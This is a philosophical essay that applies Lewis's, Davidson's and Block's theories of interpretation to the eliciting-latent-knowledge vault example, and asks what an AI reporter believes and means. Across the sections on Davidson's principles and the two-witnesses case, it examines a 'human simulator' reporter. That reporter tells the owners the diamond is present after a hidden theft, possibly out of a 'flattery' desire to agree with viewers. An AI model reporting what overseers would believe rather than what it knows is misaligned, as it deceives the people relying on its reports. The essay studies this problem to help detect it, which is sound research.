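Under *Charity*, the interpreter should take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to by our standards, allowing for his circumstances. The same way of reasoning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his, and the same basic values should roughly account for our desires and his. Lewis says "roughly" because training can change people's reasoning and values, as when someone learns to like raw eel. *Charity* and Dennett's rules both imply that, after a hidden theft, the whole system ought to believe the diamond is gone. A basic desire to agree with viewers would be strange in a person but understandable in a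 system that people trained on their own judgments.

For the human simulator alone, the principle of humanity left open whether its evidence is the predictor's whole state or only the video. P includes the causal fact that the record of tampering never affects the simulator's answer except through the video. This is a reason to count only the video as the simulator's evidence.

Under *Rationalization*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis describes Karl's behavior as bare movement, such as fingers tracing a path, rather than as signing a check. Likewise, the interpreter has to explain why a reporter prints the word "Yes" without assuming that the reporter is asserting anything. Suppose that after a hidden theft the whole system assigns a 1% probability to the diamond being there and 99% to a viewer thinking it is. If the system wants the printed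 word to fit the diamond, "Yes" has a 1% chance of success and "No" has 99%, and the chances are reversed if it wants the word to fit the viewer's opinion. So a desire to agree with viewers explains the human simulator's "Yes", and a desire to be right about the diamond explains the direct translator's "No".

*Truthfulness* links attitudes to meanings. If "Ionlay!" means a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, and should believe there is one when he hears others say it. He should also believe that others have the same desire and respond as he does, and that they expect this of him. It is not obvious that either reporter has beliefs about what its listeners expect.

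Under *Generativity*, a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, should give the meanings of all Karl's sentences. English meets this condition. The prefix reading ("According to the simulated human, …") does too, but it needs one more rule.

Under *Manifestation*, the sentences Karl could be brought to utter should normally express what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. After a hidden theft, the human simulator says "The diamond is in the room", so we should normally conclude that it accepts that sentence.

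The *triangle principle* says that Karl's beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. The direct translator passes easily. After a hidden theft, its system believes that the diamond is gone and rejects the sentence "The diamond is in the room", which has its English meaning. The system with the human simulator has a problem. By charity it believes that the diamond is gone, and by manifestation it accepts a sentence that in English says the opposite. Each reading of its "Yes" that we considered under Davidson's theory gives up something different:

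| Reading | What the system believes | Does it accept "The diamond is in the room"? | What the sentence means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The diamond is there | Yes | What it means in English | It ignores its evidence |
| Flattery | The diamond is gone | No, but says it anyway | What it means in English | It needs a special motive |
| Prefix | The diamond is gone | Yes | The simulated human thinks the diamond is there | It speaks a language nobody else uses |

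Lewis prefers to settle the attitudes first. The interpreter works out what Karl believes and wants from his evidence and all his behavior, including speech. She then finds meanings for his sentences that fit those attitudes. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes this as working headfirst. This order also removes Davidson's difficulty with the flattery reading, because Lewis's interpreter can attribute a desire to agree with viewers before she knows what any of the words mean.

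The six principles concern a system's evidence, what it does and would do, and how its attitudes and meanings fit together. None of them concerns how the system computes its answers. Lewis's 1974 interpreter has a complete description of the brain, but uses it mainly to find out the facts that the principles concern.

Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. The three readings of the simulator could be a case of this, since each has a drawback. But Lewis does not accept that two quite different interpretations could both be perfect. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he writes, they would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

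### Natural and gerrymandered contents

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argues that interpretation needs more than the fit between a subject's attitudes, evidence and behavior. He begins by showing how little we learn from that fit.

Suppose an AI that sees only the video is looking at a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. In one possible situation the diamond is there, and in another it is gone and the picture is a perfect fake. The AI has the same evidence and does the same things in both. A sensible interpretation might give these situations probabilities of 9% and 1%, and say that the AI values them at 10 and 0. (The other 90% covers situations in which the video looks different.) A second interpretation swaps these numbers, so the real diamond gets a probability of 1% and a value of 0, and the fake gets 9% and 10. The pair still has a total probability of 10%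 and still contributes 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9 to the expected value. The swapped interpretation therefore fits the AI's behavior just as well, although it describes an AI that thinks the diamond is probably gone and prefers that.

Charity rules out many such interpretations because they attribute unreasonable attitudes. Lewis adds that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how natural the contents are. A property is natural to the extent that the things that have it are really alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural. Lewis's example of a gerrymandered property in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) is being "a club or a tub or a pub". Other things equal, an interpretation with natural contents is better than one with gerrymandered contents. Lewis means that being natural is part of what makes something the content of a thought, not that people happen to be interested in natural properties.

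Lewis's main example comes from Saul Kripke. "Quadding" gives the same answers as adding for small numbers, but the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. Lewis wants to explain what makes it true that a pupil who has worked only with small numbers intends to add rather than to quadd. His answer is that adding means doing the same thing throughout, while quadding means doing different things in different cases. If nothing about the pupil favors either interpretation, the pupil intends to add. To intend to quadd, the pupil would have to do or think something that fits badly with an intention to add.

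We can compare "the diamond is there" with "a person who watched the video would say so" in the same way. The diamond is the more natural subject. Lewis contrasts a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of assorted matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is easier to refer to because he has a clear boundary, where the density and the chemical elements change abruptly. The diamond has such a boundary too. What a hypothetical viewer would say depends on a great deal that goes on in human heads, so it would take far longer to specify in terms of natural properties.

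This comparison, unlike Dennett's bit count, does not depend on who makes it. Lewis denies that properties become natural because a mind thinks in terms of them, so the human simulator's skill with human opinions does not make those opinions more eligible as contents.

In the training cases both contents fit, so the diamond, as the more natural content, is the default interpretation for both reporters. Hidden thefts may change this for the human simulator, because it still answers "Yes" when the diamond is gone. If we interpret the whole system, which has evidence of the theft, each such "Yes" counts against taking it to express a belief about the diamond. If we interpret the reporter alone and count only the video as its evidence, the same "Yes" counts against this much less. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should expect false beliefs from anyone who has lived under deceptive conditions,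 and the more natural content can survive such mistakes. Lewis says that we must balance naturalness against fit, but he doesn't say how much misfit would outweigh naturalness. In the vault with the protected scale, no hidden theft is possible, so the diamond interpretation always fits, even for the whole systems, and it keeps its advantage for both.

Naturalness also helps against the strange dictionaries that can make any consistent set of answers true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such reinterpretations to argue that nothing beyond our theories fixes what our words refer to, because anything we add to fix the reference is just more words to reinterpret. For example, if developers train a reporter to say "By 'diamond' I mean diamonds", a strange dictionary can make that sentence true as well. Lewis agrees that no statement of ours could solve the problem. His solution is that some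 things are by their nature better candidates for reference than others, whatever we say.

### Did Lewis mean this as a theory of words?

Reference magnetism is the idea that natural properties attract the meanings of our words, and philosophers often attribute it to Lewis. Schwarz, in *Against magnetism*, argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed it, and that Lewis's own account of language gives good reasons against it. Schwarz names Brian Weatherson among the philosophers who had used the idea. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson also argues against the orthodox interpretation of Lewis. He points out that most of Lewis's philosophy was in place from the beginning, and that natural properties, which Lewis introduced only in 1983, are the big exception.

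Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, and say they have "decisive evidence" about Lewis's view. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that a theory in which words get their meanings from a speaker's total theory plus naturalness does not match what Lewis wrote elsewhere. Schwarz says it gives no role to the conventions on which Lewis bases linguistic meaning, and that it can leave competent speakers not knowing what their words mean. In a 2006 draft, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz gives naturalness a limited role in Lewis's account, but thinks Lewis could have dropped it without great damage.

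The 1983 paper gives some support to both sides. In reply to Putnam, Lewis first applies naturalness directly to words. He then imagines someone objecting that Putnam treats language as an encyclopedia and forgets "the language of the pub", where people talk to one another. Lewis grants the point and applies naturalness to thought instead, hoping to interpret words afterwards through people's beliefs and desires about communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* also puts thought first. This order matches the method Lewis preferred in 1974, which makes it hard to believe that he wanted naturalness by itself to fix the meanings of words.

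The dispute affects what we should say about a very simple reporter. If naturalness directly helps determine what words refer to, the word "diamond" in its answers might refer to diamonds even if the reporter had no thoughts and nobody ever talked to it. If naturalness does so only by helping to determine what thoughts are about, we first have to find beliefs in the system, and then a practice of communication that gives its words their meaning.

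### Beliefs as inner states

By 1994, inner states had a larger place in Lewis's theory. He held that common sense associates each mental state with a typical causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause in combination with other states. A belief or desire is whatever inner state typically plays its role. That state could be activity in a brain or a pattern of charges on a silicon chip, and Lewis mentions that artificial intelligences might soon have states that play these roles.

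Lewis contrasts his view with behaviorism. A behaviorist attributes to a person whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of how the person is disposed to behave. Lewis instead interprets the person's inner state, which counts as whatever system of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of the behavior that the state typically causes. His view therefore allows for a "resolute deceiver", who will always behave as if his mental states were different from what they are. A behaviorist could not make sense of such a person.

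After a hidden theft, the predictor's state plays most of the role of a belief that the diamond is gone. Evidence of tampering causes the state, and the state guides the system's predictions and plans. In the system with the human simulator, the state does not affect what the system says in the way such a belief usually would. But Lewis allows a state to count as a belief even if it plays the role imperfectly, so the state can still be that belief. This is a reason to doubt the error reading of the whole system.

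The inner state need not contain a separate part for each belief. Lewis thinks common sense leaves open whether we represent the world with something like sentences or something like a map. A map can show that one suburb lies east of another, but no part of the map represents only that fact. For Lewis, content belongs primarily to the entire system of beliefs and desires. So his interpreter does not have to find a piece of the network that means "the diamond is gone", and the absence of such a piece would not show that the system lacked the belief.

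Lewis also begins with what is "in the head". Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed internalist one he knows of. Lewis's example is Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that the city he has heard of under that name is pretty. If Pierre had lived elsewhere, that city might have been Bristol, and his psychology would have been exactly the same. Similarly, the predictor might believe that the thing on the pedestal has left the room, and its surroundings determine whether that belief is about a diamond or a good imitation. The role of its inner state has to determine whether the belief is about the object on the pedestal or only about the picture.

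### What kind of thing is a reporter?

A state's typical role depends on what it does in other things of the same kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explains this with the Texas Instruments 58C calculator. In these calculators, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. If one calculator has a factory defect, that state might do something quite different in it. Lewis says the defective calculator still has that number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is the state's role in 58Cs generally. In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool even though we would not attribute this belief to him if we considered him alone.

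So the best interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his whole kind, including members as they might have been. It is often unclear which kind to use. Lewis first treated pain this way in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), which gives four criteria for choosing a population. Schwitzgebel (2011) sets them out in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*. The criteria favor using us, since "pain" is our word, a population that the individual belongs to, one in which the individual is not exceptional, and a natural kind such as a species. A madman who feels pain for odd reasons and reacts to it oddly is exceptional among humans, but the other criteria favor comparing him with humans. A Martian is not one of us, but the other criteria favor comparing it with Martians.

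These criteria help less with a reporter trained only once. One option is the set of its exact copies. If the owners install 1,000 copies of a human simulator in 1,000 vaults, no copy is exceptional, and each means what it would mean on its own. The nearest thing to a defective 58C would be a copy with corrupted memory.

We could also count every reporter that the same training procedure would produce from different random starting points as one kind. Suppose that 90 runs out of 100 would produce a direct translator and the other ten a human simulator. The human simulator then looks like a defective direct translator. But the calculator example relies on a hardware state that all 58Cs share, and two trained networks may use the same internal numbers for different purposes, so we would need a description of the state that applies to both networks. Lewis shows how to find such a description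 with two adding machines that store the carried digit in different registers. In both machines, the digit is in the register that a switch has selected. For the reporters, we could use "the state that makes it say that the diamond is in the room". In most reporters of this kind, that state occurs only when the predictor's model has the diamond in the room. The human simulator's "Yes" would then express a mistaken belief about the diamond, even though the simulator never uses the predictor's record of where the diamond is.

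The kind might also include only this reporter and the ways it could have been. Lewis says we might have to accept something like this for people if their brains turned out to differ enormously. If the kind is this narrow, the human simulator's own dispositions matter most, and we have less reason to call it a defective translator. Lewis says that if the criteria do not settle which kind is right, and different kinds lead to different attitudes, the attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.

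Schwitzgebel objects that all four criteria concern an individual's relations to other things. As the title of his post suggests, it would be odd if killing the rest of a population could relieve someone's pain by changing what is typical, and just as odd if developers could change what a reporter believed by deleting 90 others. Edward Elliott raises a different problem in his draft *Of Mice and Madmen*. In a large population, one individual has very little effect on how well a scheme fits overall, so a scheme could give that individual almost any consistent set of beliefs and desires and still fit as well as the best alternative. If he is right, looking at a larger family of reporters could make each one's contents less determinate.

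### In which language is the simulator truthful?

In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings, and asks what makes a population use one language rather than another. His answer is a convention of "truthfulness and trust" (quoted in *Lewis on languages and language*, 2009). People are truthful in a language if they try never to utter sentences that are untrue in it. They are trusting if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They must also expect truthfulness and trust from one another, and have reason to conform because others do. A common interest in communication sustains the convention (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes).

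Let prefixed English be the language in which each English sentence has the meaning the prefix reading gives it. In the simplified vault, all 1,000 of the human simulator's answers are true in prefixed English and 960 are true in English. The numbers are reversed for the direct translator. If truth were all that mattered, we would say that each reporter speaks the language in which all its answers are true.

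But a language also needs listeners, and when the owners hear "Yes", they come to believe that the diamond is there. In prefixed English, "Yes" would mean only that a viewer thinks so, which the owners already know if they have just watched the video. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, states Lewis's trust condition so that hearers who already believe what a sentence means don't have to start believing it, so the owners don't strictly break a convention of trust in prefixed English. But telling people what they already know communicates little, and the owners don't expect anyone to speak prefixed English.

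Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's earlier book *Convention* required only truthfulness, and wonders whether Lewis had a good reason to add trust. The vault case offers a possible reason. Everything that typical viewers sincerely say about the vault is true in prefixed English, so truthfulness alone can't show that they are speaking English instead. We also have to look at how they respond to each other's words. Someone who hears that the diamond is gone looks for the diamond, which suggests that they take the sentence to be about the diamond rather than about what a viewer thinks.

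Neither reporter clearly takes part in the convention. The direct translator never considers what its listeners expect, so it may not be truthful in Lewis's sense even though all its answers are true in English. The human simulator models a person's reasoning, but it uses the model to find an answer, not to work out how anyone will respond. Still, the words the reporters print have meanings in their owners' language, and in that language the human simulator's "Yes" after a hidden theft is false. So the prefix reading, which did well on Davidson's principle of charity, does badly here.

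The owners could change this without modifying the simulator. Suppose they learn how it works and keep using it to predict what insurance inspectors will conclude from videos the owners haven't watched. Everyone involved comes to take "Yes" to mean that the inspectors will think the diamond is there, and relies on the answers accordingly. Once this use is established, the same program would give the same answer after a hidden theft, and the answer would be true.

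## If the reporters agree on every input, does inner processing matter?

Lewis's interpreter knows how each reporter works, so Lewis can allow two reporters to differ in content even when they have a total match (the same answer to every possible input). For anyone who thinks that behavior alone fixes content, a short argument seems to rule this out:

- **Behavior premise:** The content of a system's beliefs and statements depends only on how it is disposed to behave.
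- **Sameness premise:** Two reporters with a total match are disposed to behave in the same way.
- **Conclusion:** Their beliefs and statements have the same content.

Davidson and Dennett would also consider the system's surroundings and history, but this makes no difference here, since we can suppose that both reporters are in the same vault, use the same predictor and learned from the same training data. If the argument is sound, we can't say that one reporter talks about the diamond and the other about the viewer, although we may still not know which one they both talk about.

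The philosopher Michael Dummett held something close to the behavior premise. He wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with knowing what the words mean "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. The best-known attack on this idea opens by quoting him.

### A machine that looks up its answers

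In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can respond sensibly to any series of remarks without thinking. He uses it as a counterexample to the view that any system with this ability is intelligent, by which he means able to think at all.

Block imagines programmers listing every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and storing the list in a machine. They might keep the replies consistent by imagining what one particular person would say. When someone types A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a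 toaster".

The list would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger number. He allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at each turn and 50 exchanges in the hour, which comes to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (He gives the total as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.)

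In the version of our simplified vault where tampering always shows, there are 1,000 possible inputs and one question, so a table needs only 1,000 rows, each containing a "Yes" or a "No". If we install it in place of a reporter, it answers "Yes" 900 times and "No" 100 times, on the same inputs as the direct translator and the human simulator. All three match on every input, but it is hard to believe that the table has any thoughts about diamonds.

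If the lookup table has no thoughts but a reporter with the same dispositions does, the behavior premise is false as stated. Its defenders can weaken it to the claim that behavior determines which beliefs and meanings a system has, provided it has some. Neither of our two reporters is a lookup table, so if both have beliefs, the weaker premise still implies that their beliefs have the same content.

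Block doesn't deny this weaker premise. He warns against concluding that anything that works differently from us can't think. He imagines Martians who behave like us and share our culture, but whose minds work differently, as if engineers had made different design choices. For example, one machine might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial language that needs simpler rules. Saying that only one of these methods could be thinking would be chauvinism. The difference between the two reporters is more like the difference between the Martians and us than the difference between the table and a person.

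Another of Block's machines is much closer to the human simulator. It is a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychology. If someone asks who your favorite philosopher is, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". If someone asks the robot, its computer works out from the description that you would make that sound, and the robot makes it. Block suggests that the robot simulates your thoughts without having them. To make this more convincing, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual on your psychology. This person could produce the right sound without understanding the question or the answer.

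If that is right, a human simulator might predict a viewer's words perfectly without sharing the viewer's belief that the diamond is there. But Block says this part of his case is incomplete. He denies that the robot thinks because its states don't affect one another the way our mental states do. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe carries out human inference itself, using the human variables, so its states may affect one another much as a viewer's do. And even if the robot has no thoughts of its own, it doesn't follow that its word "Heraclitus" is about you.

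### The body run from Mars

Christopher Peacocke gave a similar example in *Sense and Content* (1983), which is the source of the hollow shell that Byrne describes. In Cameron's description (*Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, 2013), a human body called "The Body" has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, which stores a vast list of conditionals about what a typical human would do, given any past history and any current stimulation. The Body therefore behaves as a person would in any circumstances. Peacocke says that it has no beliefs or desires and is only a "Martian marionette".

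Peacocke objects that nothing in The Body or its computer is organized the way we take beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions to be organized. The objection doesn't depend on the distance between them, since he accepts that a real brain could control a body by radio and still think. Byrne adds that shrinking the computer and putting it inside The Body's skull shouldn't change our verdict.

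This example is also about whether a system has beliefs at all. To show that inner facts can determine *which* beliefs a system has, we would need two systems that both have beliefs and behave alike in all circumstances, but believe different things. Neither Peacocke's example nor the lookup machine provides such a pair. The two reporters might be one, but we can't assume this because it is the point in dispute.

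### Could an interpretationist accept these machines?

Dennett objected to an early version of the lookup machine at a conference in 1978. Block reports the objection as an appeal to combinatorial explosion. Every sentence added to the conversation multiplies the number of entries, by 10¹⁵ on his estimate, so no real machine could work this way. In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the related point that the brain must represent the world economically, because it is finite, compact and fast, yet can keep learning new words and theories almost without limit. On this view, we can infer a good deal about inner processing from rich enough behavior.

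Block replies that a theory of the nature of intelligence has to cover every possible case, so it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine. Cameron, who defends interpretationism, agrees. She argues that if our concept of thought doesn't depend on what goes on inside a thinker, it is hard to see why it should depend on what physics allows.

We could instead require by definition that an intelligent system avoid the explosion. But that is a condition on how the system produces its answers, so, as Block points out, anyone who adopts it concedes that inner processing matters. He also asks how strict the condition is. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, a smaller table might pass, perhaps one restricted to the 850 words of Basic English. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since our brains may also only delay it.

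Combinatorial explosion is a good reason to expect a lot of processing in anything we meet that talks like a person. This reasoning doesn't apply to the reporters, because the table for the simplified vault has only 1,000 rows and neither reporter relies on a table anyway.

Interpretationists can also insist that the strange machines do think. Cameron reports that Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, does this for both examples. If the Martian computer runs only The Body, then The Body is a person who keeps his brain in an unusual place. If it coordinates many bodies, the believer is the Martian program. To defend the lookup machine, Dennett imagines Oscar Wilde lying awake and memorizing witty replies to likely remarks. We would still call Wilde intelligent, so perhaps the machine does its thinking at a strange time.

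Cameron finds the comparison with Wilde weak, because Wilde thought up his own replies. The machine's programmers thought up its replies, but they never had the thoughts we would attribute to it, such as that *this* sunrise is beautiful. She takes a better reason for doubting our intuition from the philosopher William Child. When we picture a lookup table, we imagine someone consulting it and copying out answers they don't understand. But nobody inside the machine is reading anything. The lookup happens beneath the level of thought, like the firing of our neurons, which we aren't aware of either. This weakens the intuition, but I doubt it's enough to remove it for a table with 1,000 rows. Someone who accepts that the table has beliefs can keep the behavior premise in full.

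McDermott argues that the lookup machine might be an intelligent program in another form. Any program that runs for a limited time can go through only finitely many states. In principle, we could automatically convert a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind into a table of everything it would say in an hour. He says that if we think the program has mental states, we should be willing to attribute them to the table too.

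His argument has an odd consequence for the reporters. Suppose we convert the direct translator into a table for the vault where tampering always shows, and then do the same with the human simulator. Because the reporters give the same answer to every input, the two tables are identical. If the conversion preserves content, and the original reporters meant different things, then two identical tables also mean different things. We could say that each table inherits its meaning from the program it came from, but then the tables would differ in meaning only because of their history. If we reject that, either the conversion can change what the answers mean, or the two reporters meant the same thing to begin with.

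The lookup machine's history, rather than its inner processing, may also give us a reason to deny that it thinks. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of him by chance. He denied that the copy would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things it seemed to talk about. We could say the same of the lookup machine. Cameron replies that such a machine could start out with a baby's responses and deal with the world for years before it talked about anything. An appeal to history doesn't help us distinguish the two reporters, because they had the same training.

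### Changing the predictor's state

Another challenge to the sameness premise is that reporters that agree on every ordinary input might still disagree when engineers change the predictor's internal state directly. Ordinary inputs reach a reporter only through the predictor, but engineers can stop the computation halfway, overwrite that state, and let the reporter answer from the new one.

Recall that T(z) is the direct translator's answer when the predictor is in state z, and q(o(z)) is the human simulator's answer, which depends on z only through the predicted video o(z). Suppose we find two states, z₁ and z₂, with the same predicted video. In z₁ the diamond is on its pedestal, and in z₂ it is gone. Then

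T(z₁) = Yes and T(z₂) = No, but q(o(z₁)) = q(o(z₂)) = Yes.

The intervention test is to set the predictor to z₁ and ask the question, then set it to z₂ and ask again. The direct translator changes its answer and the human simulator doesn't.

The two states don't have to occur together on any ordinary input. In the vault with the protected scale, the predictor never enters a state in which the diamond is gone while the scale still shows the diamond's full weight. But if the predictor has separate variables for the pedestal's contents and the scale's display, engineers can set them to that combination.

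They have to be careful about which variables they change. If they remove the diamond from the predictor's model and then let it recompute the video, the new video will show an empty pedestal and a scale at zero, and both reporters will say "No". To separate the reporters, they must hold the predicted video fixed. They can also do the reverse, and keep the diamond while changing the video. Here is what would happen if each test started from a state in which the diamond is there and the video shows it:

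| Change to the predictor's state | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond gone, video unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond there, video shows it gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamond gone, video recomputed | No | No | Yes |

The lookup table never changes its answer because it uses the original input and ignores the predictor's state. So the test distinguishes all three systems, which answer every ordinary question the same way.

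The test requires two states with the same predicted observations but a different diamond, and there may be no such states. In the version of the Game of Life where people see every cell, we can't change an object without changing the observations. The two formulas then agree for every state, and we could tell the reporters apart only by examining or altering their internal steps.

The predictor may also lack separate variables to set. If the scale's reading and the diamond's presence must always agree, a predictor that stores one number for both will predict just as well as one that stores two. With a single number, the model cannot represent "the diamond is gone but the scale shows it", and both reporters have to rely on that number. A total match makes a single number more likely, because it requires the video to reveal the diamond's location on every input.

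Even when suitable states exist, the engineers have to recognize them without relying on the reporter's answers. They could use the predictor's other predictions. For example, z₁ and z₂ might give the same video for the current plan but different videos for a plan in which a robot arm closes around whatever is on the pedestal. Another risk is that our formulas give an answer for every z, but a real trained reporter might respond erratically to an artificial state with a combination of values that never occurred in training.

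### Is the response to an intervention behavior?

If we interpret the reporter alone, its input is the predictor's state, so its answer to z₂ is ordinary behavior. The reporters then don't match on every input, even in the vault with the protected scale, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

If we interpret the predictor and reporter together, the state is internal, and setting it is more like brain surgery than asking a question. Suppose a surgeon stimulates part of your brain and you say "The diamond is gone." We have learned something about your brain, but it would be odd to call this part of how you behave. If every response to surgery counted as behavior, almost any difference in mechanism would be a difference in behavior. For example, altering one entry in the lookup machine would change only one reply, whereas a similar change in a person might affect many. The behavior premise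 would then be easy to accept, but only because "behavior" would include nearly everything about how a system works.

But keeping internal states out completely is difficult. A paralyzed person can think without being disposed to say or do anything. To handle this case, Block lets his behaviorist opponent talk about capacities instead of dispositions. A capacity is what the system does given a certain input *and* a certain internal state, such as having working nerves. The results of the intervention test have the same form: given the state z₂ and the question about the diamond, the system answers "No". An interpretationist who uses capacities to explain how a paralyzed person can think can't object to the test merely because it mentions an internal state.

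Cameron suggests that when we ask what a subject would do in an imagined situation, we may restore her power to speak or move, but perhaps shouldn't change her mental capacities, for instance by giving her a better memory. Setting the predictor to z₂ doesn't clearly break this rule, because it changes what the system takes to be the case rather than what it is able to think. We are asking whether the system would tell us that the diamond was gone if it believed so while expecting the video to look normal. We ask much the same thing about people when we wonder whether they are honest. But we can usually imagine an ordinary way for a person to come to hold the belief, and in the vault with the protected scale there is no ordinary way for the system to come to hold it.

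I would therefore keep the sameness premise for the whole systems, using "behavior" in its ordinary sense, and treat the test as evidence about mechanism. The argument from total match then depends on at least the weaker version of the behavior premise. Whether an interpretationist may give up that premise and use the test is a separate question.

### Two witnesses

Every evening, two witnesses report whether the ferry has docked. Ana watches the quay. Ben sits with his back to it and watches Carla, who nods when she sees the ferry dock. If Carla could not be wrong in any possible circumstances, Ana and Ben would always give the same report, although they arrive at it differently.

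When Ben says "The ferry has docked", he is talking about the ferry, not about Carla. What we learn from other people usually isn't about them. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant but are no evidence of his own intelligence. Similarly, Ben's perfect record is no evidence that he has good eyesight, but his reports are still about the ferry. This supports the conclusion of the argument from total match, because two speakers can reach their answers in different ways and still say the same thing.

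But Ben differs from the human simulator in one respect. If he turned around and saw an empty quay while Carla was nodding, he would stop relying on her. To make him more like the system with the human simulator, we can suppose that he always sees the quay clearly in a mirror but still says whatever Carla's nod indicates. If the mirror somehow showed him an empty quay while Carla nodded, he would know that the ferry wasn't there but say that it was. Since Carla can't be wrong, this will never happen, and his reports will always be true. His words still seem to mean what Ana's do, but we now have more reason to doubt that he is telling us what he believes.

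## Can internal mechanisms count without giving up interpretationism?

Ben's reports about the ferry stayed the same when we gave him a mirror, but we had more reason to doubt that he was telling us what he believed. An interpretationist who shares that doubt has to let some facts about internal mechanisms affect the interpretation. But if those facts settle everything, interpretation has no role.

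### When the interpreter becomes idle

Byrne describes a theory that only sounds like interpretationism. On this theory, believing that snow is white is just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white", and likewise for every other belief. We could add an ideal interpreter who knows your dispositions to produce words and looks up the matching beliefs, but adding her wouldn't change which beliefs the theory attributes to anyone. An interpreter would be just as redundant in a theory on which a system believes that the diamond is gone whenever unit 17 of its network is active.

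Byrne's test is whether a theory could do without the interpreter. That test excludes Lewis, but we can cover all three philosophers by asking about the interpreter's standards instead. These standards require that the attributed beliefs and desires be reasonable given the system's evidence and that they explain and predict what it does. A theory has given up interpretationism if inner facts fix a system's contents regardless of what those standards favor. We can check this by imagining different standards while keeping all the facts the same. If no attribution would change, the standards play no role in determining content.

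Physical facts can determine content without making the standards of interpretation redundant. As Byrne points out, an interpreter surely wouldn't interpret two subjects differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. If her judgments capture the facts about belief, there can be no difference in belief without a physical difference. This holds even when several interpretations are equally good. She couldn't call one of two exact copies of the human simulator a flatterer and the other sincere, but she could say that it is indeterminate whether each is a flatterer or sincere.

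We also have to restrict what the interpreter knows at the start, since her task would be trivial if we told her what the subject believes. In Byrne's example, if she had to know whether the Martians controlling a body really think, she would have to find out whether they were puppets of Venusians, whether the Venusians were puppets of Plutonians, and so on. So we may tell her that a distant computer moves the body, but not that a thinking being does. Similarly, we have been calling one of the predictor's variables "Is the diamond in the room?", which reveals what the variable is about. We should give the interpreter the variable without that name, along with the facts about what changes it and what it changes.

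### Five jobs for mechanism facts

Within these limits, mechanism facts could do at least five jobs:

| Job | Does interpretationism survive? | Under a training match | Under a total match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what the system would do | Yes | Shows which reporter we have before any theft | No difference in content |
| A condition for having beliefs at all | Yes | Both reporters probably pass, and dispositions separate them | No difference, unless only one passes |
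| More data for the interpretation to fit | Yes, if the standards still decide what the data show | Supports the difference in dispositions | Can separate them, if suitable internal states exist |
| Extra weight for contents that match the causal route | Yes, if other standards can outweigh it | Counts against the error reading | Can separate them, depending on the weight |
| A first layer of content | Yes, for whatever that layer leaves open | Gives them different evidence | Different evidence, but possibly the same content |

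### Finding out what a reporter would say

Interpretationists can easily accept facts about internal mechanisms as evidence, and an example from Byrne shows why they need some evidence beyond actual behavior. You glimpse a rabbit while walking alone in a forest. You think "a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and forget it before the walk is over. You definitely believed there was a rabbit, since you would have mentioned it if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. But an interpreter who knew only what you actually did would miss this belief. She might not be able to work it out even if she knew that a bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up in your brain, because she also has to know what you would have done.

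Byrne thinks this is a serious problem for Dennett and Davidson. Ordinary observers, and anthropologists among strangers, don't know a huge stock of facts about what people would have done, beyond what they can learn by watching. The problem is smaller for AI systems because, as Chalmers notes, we can know an AI system's algorithm almost completely, including what it would do under different conditions. The vault's owners may not know how to design a perfect theft, but if they find that the reporter uses only the predicted video, they can conclude that any perfect fake will get a "Yes".

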